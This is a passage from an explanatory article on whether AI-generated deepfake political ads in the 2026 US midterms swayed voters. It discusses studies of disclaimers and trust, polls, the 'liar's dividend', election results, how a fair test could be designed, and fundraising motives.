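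A later study by the AAPC Foundation also found a penalty for AI disclaimers. The researchers made two versions of a mock ad in which a mayoral candidate promotes himself and criticizes his opponent, one without AI and one with an AI-generated voice and facial expressions. They showed each version with and without a disclaimer, and participants recorded their reactions moment by moment. According to *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds* in Campaigns & Elections, approval fell sharply when the disclaimer appeared, even on the version made without AI. Disclaimers in large type reduced trust more, and many viewers missed those in small type.

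The article gives no sample size or effect size. The foundation is also tied to the consultants' trade association, whose members must follow disclaimer laws and whose representative used the findings to criticize those laws. But the result is consistent with Brennen's.

Citing the AAPC study, FiftyPlusOne argued that the ad showing a fake Talarico singing about trans children might make voters more skeptical of the claim that he supports transition for minors. This goes beyond the study's findings, because the study's mock ad did not show an opponent saying invented words, and the singing ad lacked the disclaimer that triggered the effect in the study.

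Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, found no comparable penalty for parties. The largest of their three studies included 4,451 Americans, with about equal numbers of Republicans, Democrats and independents. One group learned of deceptive uses of AI by Democrats, another learned of such uses by Republicans, and a control group received no information. Respondents disliked the deception but did not rate the responsible party significantly lower, whether they supported or opposed it.

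In the researchers' surveys, learning about deceptive uses also increased support for strict regulation, including a ban on AI development. The public therefore directed its anger more at the technology than at the party that had misused it. Jungherr and colleagues published the work in *Political Communication* in 2026, but they conducted the surveys between April and June 2024, before the boom in AI-generated ads.

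The two sets of results can both be right. Brennen's participants judged county candidates they had never heard of, while Jungherr's judged national parties they had known for years. A new candidate has more to lose from a bad first impression. Reading a description of deceptive AI also differs from watching a deepfake and then learning that the sponsor made it up.

Polls suggest a larger penalty than the experiments do. In Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life*, a May 2026 survey of 1,000 people, 44.7 percent said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they learned that the campaign had used AI for materials such as websites, ads and canvassing scripts. That included 23.8 percent who said "much less likely".

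Such answers probably overstate the votes at stake. The question included no opponent, and a Texas Republican who disliked Ken Paxton's ad could have punished him only by voting for Talarico or not voting. Dislike of AI is also common but not a majority view. In a Siena University and New York Times poll cited by FiftyPlusOne, 35 percent of registered voters considered AI mostly bad, 16 percent considered it mostly good, and 45 percent chose neither. Among Republicans, 27 percent said mostly bad and 22 percent said mostly good.

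Voters' reactions may also vary by age. Gallup found that 66 percent of adults under 30 had negative views of businesses that use AI to create ads, compared with 46 percent of those aged 60 and older. If people feel the same way about political ads, a sponsor would face less irritation from the older voters Massie thought were easiest to fool.

Sarah Kreps of Cornell told Axios that Paxton had taken an unnecessary risk by connecting himself with "all this AI backlash". The experiments support a modest version of her argument. Voters who notice the AI may think somewhat less of the sponsor, but there is little evidence that many will abandon their party over it.

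Talarico tried to increase the penalty for using fakes by making them a campaign issue. By October 2 he was running a television ad that accused Paxton of "making fake AI videos of me", according to a transcript in Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). He also denied in the ad that he belonged to the Chinese Communist Party or supported sex-change surgery for children.

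To make that reply, Talarico had to repeat the charges and pay for the airtime. Travis Ridout of the Wesleyan Media Project told Rogelberg that candidates may spend more time fighting misinformation and less presenting their own plans. An analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology made the same point to PolitiFact. An AI-generated attack could therefore help its sponsor without persuading anyone, by changing what the target talks about.

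### Do the ads erode trust in real footage?

Nathaniel Persily, co-director of the Stanford Law AI Initiative, told Axios he worries more that bad actors will dismiss real recordings as deepfakes than that people will believe fakes. The more fakes people have seen, the more easily a politician can deny a genuine video, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend."

In the John Carter experiment, a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered viewers' belief in the real confession from 2.18 to 1.49, but did not make them significantly more likely to call the video fake. They seem to have become less willing to rely on video at all, and Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against such general warnings for that reason.

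A false warning that the real video was a deepfake had a larger effect. It raised suspicion that the video was fake, and 66 percent of viewers who saw it judged Carter guilty because of the video, compared with 90 percent of those who saw no warning. But in the experiment with the vegan influencer, a false warning had no statistically clear effect on either belief. The warnings also appeared to come from a social media platform, and voters might give less weight to a politician's own denial of a damaging recording.

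Similarly, the AAPC Foundation found that a disclaimer lowered trust in the genuine footage in its ad made without AI. A law that requires warnings on too many ads could therefore increase the distrust its supporters want to prevent.

Kreps and Ridout describe two ways distrust might spread. Kreps told Axios that constant vigilance is tiring, so people may start to assume that content is fake until someone proves otherwise. Ridout described a voter who gives up and decides, "I'm not going to believe anything", and told Rogelberg that this would make it hard to vote on the basis of facts. Assuming that content is fake until it is proven real might protect people from deepfakes, but refusing to believe anything would also shield politicians from accurate reporting about their actions.

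No one can yet say how many Americans moved in either direction because of the 2026 ads. In a Marist University poll from March, 85 percent of respondents expected AI-generated political content to spread misinformation about the midterms, but the poll measured worry before most of the ads had run. To measure the ads' effect, researchers would need to ask the same people about real footage before and after the campaign, and separate that effect from the decline in trust in institutions that began long before. The best-known disputes of the campaign were about fake footage, so they provide little evidence about Persily's fear.

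### The verdict after the election

In late November 2026 NPR concluded that the ads had not swayed voters. Republican strategists nevertheless expected to keep using them. The results of the best-documented contests seem, at first, to support NPR's conclusion:

| Contest | Main targets of AI-generated attacks | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate, Republican primary | John Cornyn, Ken Paxton | Paxton |
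| Kentucky 4th District, Republican primary | Thomas Massie, Ed Gallrein | Gallrein |
| Florida governor, Republican primary | Byron Donalds | Donalds |
| Texas Senate | James Talarico | Talarico |
| Georgia Senate | Jon Ossoff | Ossoff |
| Michigan Senate | Abdul El-Sayed | El-Sayed |
| New York governor | Kathy Hochul | Hochul |
| Kentucky 6th District | Zach Dembo | Dembo |

All five Democrats in the table won. Governor Maura Healey of Massachusetts also won, but Brian Shortsleeve, who made the fake radio ad about her, had already lost his primary. In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity was far behind Josh Shapiro before her ad came out.

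The targets of these ads still won, but the results don't show whether the ads lost them votes. Without the fakes, Talarico might have won by more, or he might have won by less if a backlash against them had helped him.

The national mood makes the results even harder to interpret. Talarico and Dembo both won in places that usually vote Republican, which suggests that Republicans who ran no AI-generated ads were also facing a bad year. Suppose a race would normally be tied, but the national mood moves the margin eight points toward the Democrat and an attack ad moves it two points back. The Democrat would win by six points even though the ad helped the Republican.

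Counting wins and losses among candidates who used AI would also understate any benefit from it. Gueorguieva and colleagues examined websites, X posts and emails from the campaigns of 12,977 candidates between 2023 and 2025, and found that challengers produced significantly more detectable AI content than incumbents. Challengers usually lose, whether or not they use AI. If candidates who are behind are also more willing to take risks, as Peter Loge suggested about New York, AI users would have a poor record even if their ads had no effect.

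A candidate's loss does not show that an AI ad against them worked. The editor of a website that reposted *Why deepfake political ads are fooling older Americans* (McLaughlin, 2026) added a note that Massie and Cornyn, who were both targets of such ads, had lost. But their campaigns or allies had also used AI against their opponents, Gallrein and Paxton, who won. Trump had endorsed both winners, which may have affected the results more than any video did.

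A fair test would compare similar voters who differ only in which ads they saw. Streaming services and websites can show different ads to different households, so a sponsor or research team could randomly divide households into three groups. The first would see the AI-generated attack ad, the second would see the same accusation in a conventional ad with a real photograph and a printed quotation, and the third would see neither. Comparing the first group with the third would show whether the attack worked, and comparing it with the second would show whether AI made the attack more effective.

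Such a test would have to be very large. For two groups of equal size and a race that is close to even, the standard formula for the number of voters needed in each group is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ d²

where d is the difference in vote share that the researchers want to detect. The other numbers give them an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference and a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. For a difference of one percentage point, each group needs about 39,000 voters. For two points, it needs about 10,000. The real numbers would be higher because some households would miss the ad or refuse to answer a survey.

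An experiment with 275 people can detect a large change in beliefs about John Carter but would almost certainly miss a one-point shift in an election. Such a shift could matter in a close race. Donalds led by 1.4 points when the Associated Press called the governor's race for him.

Researchers who cannot assign ads at random could compare neighboring counties in different television markets, only one of which received the ad. They would have to account for the fact that sponsors often choose markets where they expect voters to be persuadable.

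NPR's conclusion is reasonable if it means that the ads produced no large, visible swing toward their sponsors. The results can't show that the ads changed no votes, since they are also consistent with small effects that varied from ad to ad.

### Attention and fundraising

Sponsors may keep running AI-generated ads for reasons that have little to do with undecided voters. In what it called speculation, FiftyPlusOne suggested that the ads are meant to spread among online influencers who already support the candidate. That could bring in donations, followers and a national profile. The article's example was Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles who became prominent partly through AI-generated videos, many of them made by fans. It also noted that supporters in other states can't vote in a city election.

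Attention helps little-known candidates more than well-known ones. Greg Dolezal, a Georgia state senator, faced four other current or former legislators in a 2026 race. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that he saw his AI spots as this year's version of Governor Brian Kemp's "shotgun" ad, a provocation intended to make voters remember his name. Such an ad can work even on voters who find it tasteless, as long as they recognize the candidate's name on the ballot.

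Citizens for Sanity also seems to have sought publicity for its ad showing Talarico singing. According to The Bulwark, the group "proudly leaked" that it was spending six figures on the ad. The controversial fake video of Schumer had already drawn more than a million views without any spending on airtime.

This explanation does not fit every sponsor. A super PAC funded mostly by a few billionaires has little need for small donations from excited viewers. Sponsors who wanted only online attention could have posted their videos for free, yet Deck reports $187 million of spending to promote AI-generated ads. At least some of the people who spent that money must have expected the ads to influence voters.

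The fundraising theory would be fairly easy to check for candidates' campaigns, since federal campaign reports give the dates of itemized donations. Researchers could see whether contributions rose in the days after a campaign released an AI-generated ad, and whether they rose more than after its conventional ads. The comparison could include even donations of a few dollars, since many small donations arrive through online platforms that also report them by date.
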